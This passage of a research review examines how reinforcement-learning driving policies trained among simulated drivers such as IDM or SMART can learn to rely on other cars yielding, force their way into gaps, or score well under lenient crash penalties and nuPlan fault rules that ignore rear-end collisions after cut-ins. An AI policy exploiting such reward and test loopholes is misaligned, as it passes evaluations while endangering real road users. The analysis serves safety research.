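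Standard realism tests can miss this problem too. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a popular benchmark for simulated traffic, the model under test controls the ego vehicle as well as the other cars. It scores well by keeping the whole scene close to the recording, and it can avoid collisions by coordinating all the cars. A high score therefore does not show how the other cars would respond to an ego vehicle controlled by a different program.

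### Reliance without a reward for speed

Forcing requires some gain from taking the gap, but a policy can come to rely on yielding without any such gain. Suppose that the ego vehicle and another car are on course to collide, and that the ego vehicle can either brake, at a small penalty *k* for discomfort, or carry on. If it carries on, the other car fails to stop with probability *q*, and the resulting crash brings a penalty *C*. Braking is the better choice when *q* × *C* is greater than *k*. With a crash penalty of 200 and a discomfort penalty of 0.01, a failure rate above 0.005% makes braking worthwhile. If the other car always stops, braking only lowers the reward, so training gradually removes it.

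Even if braking doesn't lower the reward, training doesn't favor it, because not braking brings the same reward. What the policy does then depends on its starting weights and on what it learned in other situations. This fits the explanation that Gulino, Fu and colleagues gave for their Waymax policy, whose reward contained no bonus for speed.

The policy still receives some collision penalties. An IDM car cannot prevent the policy from hitting it from behind, so the policy learns to brake for traffic ahead. But it gets little practice with cars that should brake for it but do not.

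*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a policy with a similar gap in experience. It was trained only among simple simulated drivers who never changed lane, then tested in mixed traffic. In some tests, the ego vehicle and a car alongside moved into the middle lane at once and collided. In others, the ego vehicle pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead did. Neither situation had occurred in training. When the researchers excluded these cases, the rate of constraint violations fell significantly. This supports the idea that a policy fails to learn avoidance where its simulated traffic never requires it, although the training traffic here lacked lane changes, not drivers who fail to yield. The researchers suggest adding a rule that sends the car back to its original lane, but such rules only work for conflicts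 that a developer has already identified.

### Rewards that tolerate crashes

A simulator with lifelike drivers would make the crash penalty effective again, but the penalties in published work are often far too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Seven of the nine reward functions they could compare gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

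Knox and colleagues then applied the break-even calculation to a whole trip, working out how often a policy could crash before staying parked became the better option. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score better than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, which they say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

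Small penalties are still in use. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle. On those two terms alone, setting off scores better than staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below 25/35, or about 71%. The penalty for leaving the road is 15, so a policy that had to choose between hitting a car and swerving off the road would lose fewer points by hitting the car.

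To make a policy refuse gaps in which one follower in 100,000 would fail to brake, the crash penalty must be about 100,000 times the gain from taking the gap. Designers have a practical reason to set it much lower, because an untrained policy crashes often and a very large penalty can teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it does not justify a final reward that is lenient on crashes. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

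How designers choose the crash penalty may matter as much as its size. For eight of the publications that Knox and colleagues examined, the authors described how they had designed their reward. In all eight cases, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the policy's behaviour seemed satisfactory. If the simulated drivers prevent most crashes, designers using this method cannot tell when the crash penalty is too small, because the policy will look safe with almost any value.

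Designers also add rewards for behaviour they associate with good driving. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this. One of the rewarded behaviours was passing other vehicles, and such a bonus directly increases the gain from forcing a gap.

Many reward functions also leave out near-collisions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if only collisions are penalized, a near-collision scores the same as safer driving. The policy then receives no penalty for a merge that makes the follower brake at 6 m/s² and leaves two metres to spare. Penalizing the policy for the braking it causes could discourage such a merge even in a simulator where every follower stops in time.

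### Speeding up to keep another car out

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA (Kamenev, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a driving policy that learned to block other drivers. In *PredictionNet*, they first trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict how all the vehicles in a scene would move. They then used the network as a simulator to train the policy, PredictionNet-RL, which controlled only the ego vehicle's acceleration.

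In one task, the ego vehicle followed a lead car while a neighbouring car tried to cut in between them. The policy learned to speed up and close the gap. Kamenev and colleagues report a failure rate of 2% for this policy, compared with 88% for their adaptive cruise control and 56% for the original network, which imitated human driving.

These percentages come from very few tests. The paper refers to ten test episodes in one place and ten runs in another. Ten episodes could only give multiples of 10%, so each run presumably contained several episodes. Fifty episodes would fit all three results, with 44, 28 and 1 failures, but the paper does not give a total. The contrast with cruise control is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, although the learned policy's true failure rate could easily be several times higher than 2%.

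A more serious limitation is that the neighbouring car started to cut in when it observed a gap, so the ego vehicle could prevent the manoeuvre by closing the gap. Kamenev and colleagues do not describe any test in which the neighbour kept coming, as a driver might if they were already halfway across or their lane was about to end. The policy could learn that closing the gap works without learning what happens when the other driver does not give way.

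The reward made blocking even more attractive. An episode ended with a penalty of 1 if the neighbour cut in, and a collision carried the same penalty. If the neighbour was certain to cut in unless blocked, letting it in guaranteed the penalty, while blocking incurred it only if the cars collided. Ignoring the smaller reward terms for smooth following, blocking was therefore the better choice unless a collision was certain.

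The researchers wanted blocking here because they aimed to prevent aggressive cut-ins. They had also used the prediction network to help control a real car for about 530 kilometres, but they left transferring the learned policy to a real vehicle for future work.

In the second task, the lead car braked hard at random, whatever the ego vehicle did. The same training method produced a more cautious policy, which kept its speed down and had a failure rate of 0%, compared with 100% for cruise control and 60% for the imitation network.

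## What happens when the simulated drivers are replaced?

Researchers can test whether a policy depends on its driver model by running a cross-play test, in which the policy drives among cars controlled by a model that wasn't used in its training. If it collides more often, it may have relied on the original drivers to avoid it. But the new traffic may simply be harder, or it may cause crashes that no policy could prevent. The best check is to compare the policy with a second one trained in the same way, but among the new drivers.

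### From IDM to replay in Waymax

In 2023, Fu and colleagues published the first clear measurement of this kind, and it included such a second policy. They used DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. They trained some policies among replayed cars and others among IDM cars, repeating each kind of training three times from different random starting points. They then tested the policies in both kinds of traffic, in eight-second episodes. The reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road.

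| Training traffic | Test traffic | Episodes with a collision | Episodes off the road | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replay | 8.67% (± 0.97) | 5.16% | 194% |
| Replay | IDM | 4.91% (± 0.70) | 4.31% | 215% |
| IDM | Replay | 25.15% (± 0.76) | 4.91% | 163% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% (± 0.31) | 3.74% | 178% |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the three training runs. The policies that trained with IDM cars collided 3.9 times as often once replayed cars took their place. (The text of the paper gives the increase as "over 4x", which is slightly more than its own table supports.)

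Some of the increase is an artefact, because replayed cars also hit an ego vehicle that is merely slow, and Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles as a collision, whoever caused it. The replay-trained policies provide a rough estimate of this effect. Their collision rate was only 3.8 percentage points higher among replayed cars than among IDM cars, compared with 18.7 points for the IDM-trained policies, which suggests that the artefact accounts for about a fifth of the increase.

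The true share could be larger, because the replay-trained policies had practised with cars that never brake for them. They may have learned to keep moving to avoid being hit from behind, which real traffic rarely requires to the same degree. They did cover more distance than the IDM-trained policies in the same replayed traffic, although the distance varied a lot between training runs. A breakdown of who hit whom would show how much this matters, but the published rates combine all collisions.

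Because the reward included nothing for progress, the result is evidence of reliance on yielding, and not of forcing.

The policies trained with IDM cars were also not highly tuned to IDM traffic. A best response to IDM cars would do at least as well among them as any other policy, yet the replay-trained policies collided slightly less often in IDM traffic than the IDM-trained ones (4.91% against 6.50%). The gap is small for three training runs, but an effective exploit should have given the IDM-trained policies a clear advantage. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that under a reward like this one, the best policy in reactive traffic is to stay parked. The Waymax policies had not learned to do that either, and drove much further than the recorded humans. They look more like mediocre drivers whose mistakes the IDM cars had masked. Fu and colleagues say they chose simple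 designs and expect later work to improve on them considerably, so the experiment leaves open whether a stronger learner would show the same weakness.

### From IDM to learned traffic agents in nuPlan

Replayed cars are a harsh replacement for IDM cars because they don't brake in response to the ego vehicle, as real drivers usually do. In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues reported a gentler test in nuPlan, using the learned model SMART, which they trained on nuPlan's recordings. Every half second in the simulation, SMART used the current scene to select the most probable next movement for each vehicle. They tested 13 driving policies, which nuPlan's users call planners, along with a replay of the ego vehicle's original human driver.

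nuPlan gives each 15-second scene a score from 0 to 100. It is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, but it drops to zero if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area or has an at-fault collision with another road user.

CaRL is the most relevant planner here because it was the only one in the comparison trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Jaeger and colleagues rewarded it for the percentage of the route it completed, reduced that reward for faults such as speeding, and ended the episode after a collision. At first, their nuPlan policies drove aggressively and did too little to avoid collisions. The scenes are short, so a policy that finished its route early could then crash without losing any reward. The researchers corrected this by making 60 of the 100 available points a bonus for surviving to the end of the scene.

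CaRL trained against IDM agents in only about half its episodes, although Hagedorn and colleagues describe it as trained with them. For each episode, Jaeger and colleagues chose at random, with equal probability, between IDM traffic and log replay, in which no car brakes for CaRL. If CaRL could not tell the two apart, forcing a gap that required another car to brake would have failed half the time. The manoeuvre would then have been worthwhile only if the reward gained when it succeeded exceeded the reward lost in a crash. CaRL would have had trouble telling them apart because it sees other vehicles' current positions and speeds but not their past movements, although IDM cars follow the centre of their lane exactly, which might distinguish them. CaRL is therefore a poor test of what happens when a policy trains against IDM alone.

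On Val14, a set of 1,090 mostly routine scenes, CaRL's score fell from 93 to 90 when SMART replaced IDM, but it moved from a three-way tie for first place to sole first place. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes, its score fell from 85 to 82, eight points ahead of the next planner. The replayed human, who could not exploit anything, lost four points on Val14 and five on Test14-hard, more than CaRL on both. CaRL also lost less than planners trained purely by imitating recordings, which lost an average of 5.2 points on Val14 even though they had never had the opportunity to adapt to IDM cars.

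However, Val14 is a weak test of forcing. PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, also scored 93 among IDM cars even though it cannot change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough to do well on this benchmark. A policy could have learned to force its way into other lanes without the average score changing much.

Hagedorn and colleagues found that scores for lane changes and some turns fell less than scores for other types of scene, or even rose, because SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes and IDM cars do not. Planners that had been exploiting IDM cars in lane changes should have lost the most in these scenes.

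### Lane changes in dense traffic

CaRL did much worse in one part of the study. Hagedorn and colleagues also used 30 lane-change scenes, ten at each of three traffic densities, from interPlan, a benchmark that adds cars to recorded scenes to make them harder. The table gives the scores of five planners, with IDM traffic first and SMART traffic second.

| Planner | Method | Low density | Medium density | High density |
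|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |

Hagedorn and colleagues interpret CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 as sensitivity to the traffic it trained in. They may be right, but the fall doesn't establish this, because PlanCNN fell from 61 to 0 even though it learned from recordings and never trained against IDM cars. If CaRL had learned to depend on IDM's yielding, it would probably also have done worse at lower densities, but it improved.

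There were also only ten scenes at each density, so a single scene can move the average by up to ten points. CaRL's loss of 37 points means that at least four of the ten scenes scored worse, and its gain of 11 at medium density could come from two scenes. Because SMART always chose the most probable movement, each scene had only one outcome, so there is no measure of how much chance affected the scores.

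The task partly explains why so many planners failed. At high density there is often no gap to move into. A planner that stays in its lane keeps part of its score, while one that attempts the change may score nothing. IDM cars open a gap for any vehicle that enters their lane, which can make an otherwise impossible lane change feasible for any planner that attempts it, whether or not it learned to do so from IDM.

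In one of the dense scenes, CaRL suddenly changed lane inside an intersection and collided with a SMART car. This is the closest the study comes to showing a forcing manoeuvre that failed because the other driver did not make room. Finding out whether such behaviour comes from the training traffic would require training one copy of CaRL only among IDM cars and another only among SMART cars, then testing each copy in both kinds of traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL against SMART as a next step.

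### A second replacement with the opposite effect

A month later, Peng and colleagues published nuPlan-R, which also replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned agents. Its agents use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible set of trajectories remains. Both groups tested several of the same planners on Test14-hard.

| Planner | IDM → SMART | IDM → nuPlan-R |
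|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 → 41 | 43 → 46 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and imitation) | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |

The two groups' IDM scores differ by no more than about a point, so the disagreement must come almost entirely from the replacement drivers. Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had hidden learned planners' ability to interact with others. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that it had made nearly every planner look better than it was, though they also found that it hid some skill at interaction.

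A likely reason is that nuPlan-R's traffic stays closer to the recordings. Its learned model controls only the vehicles that interact most strongly with the ego vehicle. Peng and colleagues select these vehicles by distance, relative speed and heading, and the others replay their recorded trajectories. The model also receives a goal for each vehicle it controls, presumably taken from the recording. SMART, by contrast, controls all the simulated vehicles.

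The replayed human's score supports this explanation. A replay can only score well if the other cars do roughly what they did in the recording, and in nuPlan-R its score rose by 17 points. On a more typical selection of scenes, Peng and colleagues report nuPlan-R scores of 94 for the replayed human, 85 for PlanTF, 88 for Diffusion Planner and 91 for PDM-Closed. Jaeger and colleagues tested the same four on Val14 with ordinary log replay. The replayed human and PlanTF got the same scores as in nuPlan-R, while Diffusion Planner scored 90 and PDM-Closed 93. The scenes were different, but the similar results suggest that nuPlan-R scores planners much as a replay does. That would favour planners trained to imitate recordings, since they would meet the situations they had learned from.

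One figure does not fit this account well. Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART cars stay within 0.75 metres of their recorded positions on average over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. If SMART traffic follows the recordings that closely, the replayed human should have done better in it than in IDM traffic. The scored scenes last nearly twice as long as that eight-second window, so small deviations have more time to grow, but the published results do not show whether this explains the mismatch.

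IDM traffic also has faults that lower some scores. Jaeger and colleagues report that in Val14, the replayed human scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions when the other cars were replayed from the log, but only 85.6 when they were IDM cars. The human's driving was identical in both cases, but the IDM cars were in different places and sometimes in the way. Replacing them can therefore raise a planner's score by removing obstacles that real traffic would not have contained, and such an increase is not evidence of whether the planner had been exploiting anything.

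The way nuPlan calculates progress may also contribute to the changes in its scores. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) examined how much a score can depend on resemblance to the recorded human. In 150 Waymax scenes, they tested a controller that follows a ranked list of driving rules. On 16 safety and traffic rules that do not refer to the recording, its average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below the replayed human's, although it did two to three points worse on three of them. On two rules that measure closeness to the recorded route, it was 10.1 points below. Driving as the human did becomes harder as the other cars react more, and Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that this partly explains the score changes.

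nuPlan does contain such a measure. Progress relative to the recorded human makes up 5/16 of the weighted average, and a planner that covers less than a fifth of the human's distance scores zero for the scene. A planner that sensibly waits for a SMART car that was not there in the recording will therefore lose points. This could account for some of the losses with SMART, but it explains the gains in nuPlan-R only if that traffic remains close to the recording. Hajieghrary and colleagues did not test it in nuPlan or vary the traffic agents themselves.

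nuPlan-R has a more basic limitation as evidence about exploits, which is that none of the planners Peng and colleagues tested had learned by reinforcement in IDM traffic. The clearest losers were PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid, and they suggest that rule-based planners may benefit from IDM's simplicity. If so, the fit came from the people who designed and tuned those planners, and not from trial and error by a learning program.

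### Which collisions count

Jaeger and colleagues also tested a version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan's score. It scored 97.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions among replayed cars and 97.1 among IDM cars, whereas the collision rate in Waymax nearly quadrupled. However, the two simulators count different collisions, and nuPlan excludes the kind that a reckless cut-in typically causes.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, list the three cases in which nuPlan holds the ego vehicle responsible:

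- It hits something stationary.
- Its front hits a moving road user.
- Its side touches another road user while it is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

The list does not include being hit from behind. Suppose that in the earlier example of a 12-metre cut-in, the driver behind does not brake at all. By the time of the crash, the ego vehicle is fully in its new lane and is hit at the rear, so nuPlan records no at-fault collision. The rule depends only on the geometry of the contact, not on how the cars came to be there. If the other car had hit the ego vehicle's side while the ego vehicle was still straddling the lane marking, the collision would have counted.

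The rest of the score does not correct for this. nuPlan's time-to-collision measure fails a planner if a collision would occur in less than 0.95 seconds at constant speed and heading, but Dauner and colleagues note that it excludes some cases, such as vehicles behind the ego vehicle. The comfort measure covers only the ego vehicle's movements. The cut-in could therefore end in a crash and still receive full marks. It could also raise the progress score if the planner would otherwise have fallen behind the recorded human.

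Dauner and colleagues give a sensible reason for the rule: most of the other road users in nuPlan do not react. That reason is much weaker when the traffic is reactive, but Hagedorn and colleagues use the same scoring with SMART. If a SMART car failed to stop for a planner that had cut in, the planner would not have lost points. The small drop in CaRL's score on Val14 therefore does not rule out that it forces its way into lanes.

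Other benchmarks and training programs treat the same event differently. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, states that a moving ego vehicle is not at fault for contacts at its rear, but Distelzweig and colleagues count a rear contact if it happens while the ego vehicle is changing lanes.

| Benchmark or training program | The ego vehicle cuts in and the car behind hits its rear |
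|---|---|
| nuPlan | Not counted |
| *nuReasoning* | Not counted |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Counted during the lane change |
| CARLA | Counted |
| Waymax | Counted, like every other overlap |
| CaRL's training in nuPlan | Ends the episode, unless the ego vehicle is stationary |

Counting every rear contact creates the opposite problem, because the policy is then held responsible for some crashes that other drivers cause. Jaeger and colleagues report that one of CaRL's two main failures in CARLA occurs when another car runs a red light and hits it from behind. CARLA counts these collisions against CaRL. A fair rule would have to account for the seconds before the contact, including who entered whose lane and whether the driver behind had time to respond.

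The choice of rule matters even more if developers use it as a reward. nuPlan's rule does not penalize the policy for a rear-end crash after a cut-in, so the policy should learn to take the gap however often the driver behind fails to brake. Replacing IDM with perfectly realistic drivers would not change that. CaRL's training avoided the problem by ending the episode after any contact while the policy's car was moving.

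Fault rules can also influence the driver models. ReactSim-Bench, from Zhang and colleagues, tests simulated drivers and counts their at-fault collisions with the automated car. These include any in which the simulated driver's front bumper touches the automated car. A driver model therefore loses points if it fails to stop for a sudden cut-in, even if no human could have stopped in time. Developers who tune their models to reduce this count will produce drivers who yield more reliably than people do, and a policy could then learn to exploit them.

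### Measuring what the ego vehicle imposes on others

A forcing manoeuvre adds to the collision count only when the other driver fails to prevent the crash. IDM cars almost always prevent it when another car cuts in, so a test in IDM traffic needs a measure that does not depend on whether a crash occurs.

One option is to calculate how hard the following driver would have to brake, using only the positions and speeds at the moment when the ego vehicle enters the lane. If the gap is *s*, the follower is faster by Δ*v* and the driver takes a time *t* to react, the required deceleration is

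Δ*v*² / (2 × (*s* − Δ*v* × *t*))

as long as the ego vehicle holds its speed. If Δ*v* × *t* is as large as *s*, the cars touch before the driver brakes. The next table applies this to four merges in front of a car doing 25 m/s. It also gives the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, and the time gap, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed.

| Gap | Ego vehicle's speed | Time to collision | Time gap | Braking needed, no delay | Braking needed, 1.5 s delay |
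|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 20 m/s | 2.4 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 20 m/s | 5.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 8.0 s | 1.6 s | 0.3 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 12 m | 25 m/s | None | 0.5 s | 0 | 0 |

Adding a human delay nearly triples the braking needed for the closest merge but hardly changes it for the most distant one. The last row shows why the time gap is needed as well. The cars are travelling at the same speed, so there is no predicted collision and no need to brake, but the follower has only half a second of space if the ego vehicle slows down.

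nuPlan's limit of 0.95 seconds would not flag any of these merges at the moment of entry, even if it applied to vehicles behind. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the follower would have to come within 4.75 metres first.

Zhang and colleagues count the simulated vehicles whose time to collision with the automated car becomes risky. They use this count to judge the driver models, but it could be adapted to judge the policy by including only followers whose lane the automated car had entered in the previous few seconds. The online catalogue *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles* provides formulas for many other measures of how dangerous a situation is.

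Researchers can also measure how much the follower actually brakes after a merge. To separate the ego vehicle's effect from ordinary slowing, they can run the same scene twice, once with the merge and once with the ego vehicle staying in its lane, and compare the follower's speed. This works best with a driver model that brakes as people do. IDM would exaggerate the merge's effect on the follower, and a simulator that caps IDM's braking would give the same figure for a mildly rude merge as for a dangerous one.

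Neither calculation is enough to identify a forcing manoeuvre, because human drivers also make others brake when they merge. The recordings behind nuPlan and Waymax contain many such merges, so researchers could apply the same formula to them and compare how much braking people and policies require from the driver behind. A policy that has learned to exploit IDM cars should require hard braking much more often than people do, even if its collision rate in the simulator is close to zero.

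## Are driver models learned from recorded traffic harder to exploit?

A driver model fitted to recordings should be harder to exploit than IDM. Recorded drivers react late, differ from one another and occasionally fail to give way, and a good model can reproduce these behaviors. But some of that variety can disappear when a developer runs the model in a simulator. The recordings also contain few very close cut-ins and almost no crashes, so the model is least reliable in the situations that a policy is most likely to exploit.

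### How SMART works

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds its vocabulary of half-second movements by cutting up recorded trajectories and grouping similar pieces. The 7-million-parameter version has 1,024 of these movements, or tokens, for vehicles, and separate vocabularies for cyclists and pedestrians. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 12.5 metres in one token if it holds its speed and 12 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s².

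The network predicts a car's next token from the car's own recent tokens, those of road users within 50 metres, and a map of the nearby road. It outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training increases the probability of the token that the recorded driver used next.

In a simulation, the program picks a token for each car, moves all the cars forward by half a second, adds the new positions to the history and repeats. Each prediction builds on earlier ones, so the simulated cars are prone to drift, like a cloned driving policy. To prepare the network for this, Wu and colleagues sometimes replace a token in the training data with a similar but incorrect one, so that the network learns to continue from a slightly wrong position.

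### How much of the variety survives

Unlike IDM, SMART allows a range of possible movements in each situation. Suppose that, in situations the network cannot tell apart, 97% of recorded drivers braked and 3% did not. The training penalty is lowest when the network gives braking a probability of 97%. If the simulator picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, a policy that forces its way in will sometimes meet a driver who does not brake. The network can also learn human reaction delays from the recordings.

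If the simulator always picks the most probable token, as it did in Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, the 3% never occur and the follower brakes every time. A policy trained in such traffic could learn to rely on other cars yielding, much as it would among IDM cars.

Wu and colleagues instead choose at random among the five most probable tokens. They found that always taking the top token makes traffic less varied, while unrestricted random choice can let errors build up into unrealistic motion. Their compromise still excludes any reaction ranked sixth or lower.

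Long lapses of attention are especially hard to reproduce. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds would appear as four tokens in a row without braking. SMART takes a car's previous tokens into account, so it could learn that a driver who has not yet reacted may still not react. But it would need enough recorded examples to learn this, and it receives no information about where the driver is looking. If it did not learn this, and each token independently had a 3% chance of being such a lapse, four in a row would occur less than once in a million attempts.

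### Reacting to a car that leaves the recording

SMART generalizes well to unfamiliar places. A version trained only on nuPlan scored 0.72 on Waymo's realism benchmark, compared with 0.76 for one trained on Waymo's own recordings. But both datasets consist of ordinary driving, so when a policy forces its way into a very small gap, SMART has to extrapolate, and its training doesn't ensure that the simulated driver will react as a human would.

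In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results from ReactSim-Bench, which tests how learned traffic agents respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. They used an existing planner to generate alternative paths for the ego vehicle in nuPlan scenes, such as a different turn, a lane change or an unexpected stop. After filtering these by rule and by hand, they kept 2,636 scenes in which the new path put pressure on other road users but left them a reasonable way to avoid a crash. When the other cars replayed their recorded trajectories, 83% of the scenes contained a collision with the ego vehicle.

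The next table compares six learned models. In the realism test, the model drives every car, including the ego vehicle. In the reaction test, the ego vehicle follows its new path regardless of what the other cars do. The collision figures include only collisions with the ego vehicle that the benchmark attributes to the simulated driver.

| Driver model | Average distance from recorded positions | Collisions per 100 scenes, realism test | Collisions per 100 scenes, reaction test |
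|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 14.1 |

SMART's collisions rose elevenfold in the reaction test, partly because the task is harder. The ego vehicle is on a collision course and takes no action to avoid anyone. MTR deviates from the recordings more than twice as much as VBD, but it has about a third fewer collisions in the reaction test, though more close calls. A developer who chose between the two on realism alone would pick VBD, which collides more often with an unpredictable ego vehicle.

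Zhang and colleagues also cite CATK, which is more realistic than SMART but reacts slightly worse. This is much weaker evidence, since the difference in the reaction test is about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, but it does suggest that CATK's extra training didn't improve its reactions. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) describes that training, in which the model generates its own trajectories and, among the likely ones, follows whichever stays closest to the recording. This teaches a car to recover from its own mistakes, but gives it little practice reacting to another car that departs from its recorded path.

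The benchmark has no human drivers for comparison, so its collision counts do not show whether SMART cars yield too often or too rarely. Training among them could make a policy too timid if people would avoid nearly all these crashes, but if people would avoid fewer, the policy could still learn to force its way in. Even if SMART cars yield at a realistic rate on average, a policy could learn which kinds of cut-in they always yield to. The benchmark does not search for such weak points, because the ego vehicle's paths are fixed in advance.

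Cars driven by learned models can also move in physically impossible ways. SMART's rate of infeasible acceleration was 9.7%, compared with 0.2% for the recorded cars. Its token vocabulary may be partly responsible, since two successive tokens that differ in length by 1.5 metres imply an acceleration of 6 m/s². TrajTok, which uses a redesigned vocabulary, had a rate of 3.2%. These figures combine braking with speeding up, so they do not show how often an impossible stop saved the ego vehicle from a collision.

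Zhang and colleagues found that updating the model's predictions more than once a second generally improved the simulated cars' reactions, because the cars received information about the ego vehicle's actual movements sooner. For some models, however, very frequent updates made errors accumulate faster.

### Crashes missing from the recordings

Driving datasets contain almost no examples of drivers failing to prevent a crash, because crashes are rare and the drivers and safety operators who collect the data usually resolve conflicts before they become serious. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns what happens after a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tests the consequences.

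The study concerns world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would show if the car followed a given path. The researchers selected 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes involving the car with the camera. For each crash, they gave each model one frame from shortly before the collision and the path the car took, but no information about how other road users would move. They checked by eye whether the generated video showed a collision.

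The videos started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced few collisions from any of these points, although the number rose with later starts. Even at half a second, Vista produced a collision in only 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Anyone involved has very little time left to prevent the crash by then, so ordinary uncertainty about the future cannot explain such low figures.

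When the models avoided the crash, the camera car most often left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together these accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cases. In roughly another quarter, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. For example, Vista removed a van that was about to hit the car.

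Only some of these failures resemble that of a simulated driver who always yields, but any of them could teach a policy that a dangerous action is safe. A simulator built on SMART would not have the most common fault, because the policy, not the model, controls the ego vehicle. The ReactSim-Bench results show that cars controlled by SMART do crash when the ego vehicle behaves unexpectedly. However, a car that crashes because its model extrapolates badly cannot replace one that crashes as often as a human driver would and for similar reasons.

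To address this, the researchers trained a new model on a mix of routine driving and accident videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. At half a second before impact, it produced a collision in 86% of the crash scenes. Its training videos and the test scenes came from the same accident collection, which may explain some of its advantage.

The researchers checked for false alarms with 50 crash-free clips from that collection and 100 from nuScenes, a dataset of routine driving. The new model produced a collision in 8% of the crash-free dashcam clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. None of the models exceeded 1% on nuScenes. So the new model had not simply learned to produce a crash whenever it was given dashcam footage.

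The improvement also affected the choice of action. In one test, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy that moved into its path. A program scored the videos each model generated for braking and for carrying on, then chose the action with the higher score. Once the dummy had started to cross, the program chose braking every time with the new model, but only 30% of the time with Vista. Before the crossing, it chose braking unnecessarily in 10% of cases with the new model and in none with Vista. The test had only six trials, with five decisions before and five during each crossing.

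A model that can represent crashes may still get their frequency wrong. About 40% of the distinct training clips contained a crash, far more than in normal traffic. A simulator with too many crashes would discourage a driving policy from making reasonable merges, so its designers would need to correct the frequencies using other data. The new model is also much too slow for reinforcement learning, as it takes 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video.

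### Conditioning on a plan and carrying it out

Planners also use learned models to forecast what other vehicles will do, which raises a related problem. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) gave the forecasting network the ego vehicle's planned path as an extra input, so that a planner could account for its influence on others. They trained the network on 19 million recorded scenes, using the path a car actually followed as its "plan". The extra input reduced the error in predicting the other vehicles by about 10%.

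The planner can then predict what other drivers will do if the ego vehicle follows a certain path. As in Sadigh and colleagues' leader-follower game, the ego vehicle acts and everyone else adapts. But the network learned what other drivers did in recordings where a car followed that path, and in those recordings the car's driver was also reacting to them. That driver often went ahead because someone had already started to make room.

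Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, describe this as the difference between observing an action and intervening to impose it. They write the second case with the symbol "do". The two probabilities are related as follows:

P(others' path | ego path) ∝ P(others' path | do(ego path)) × *W*

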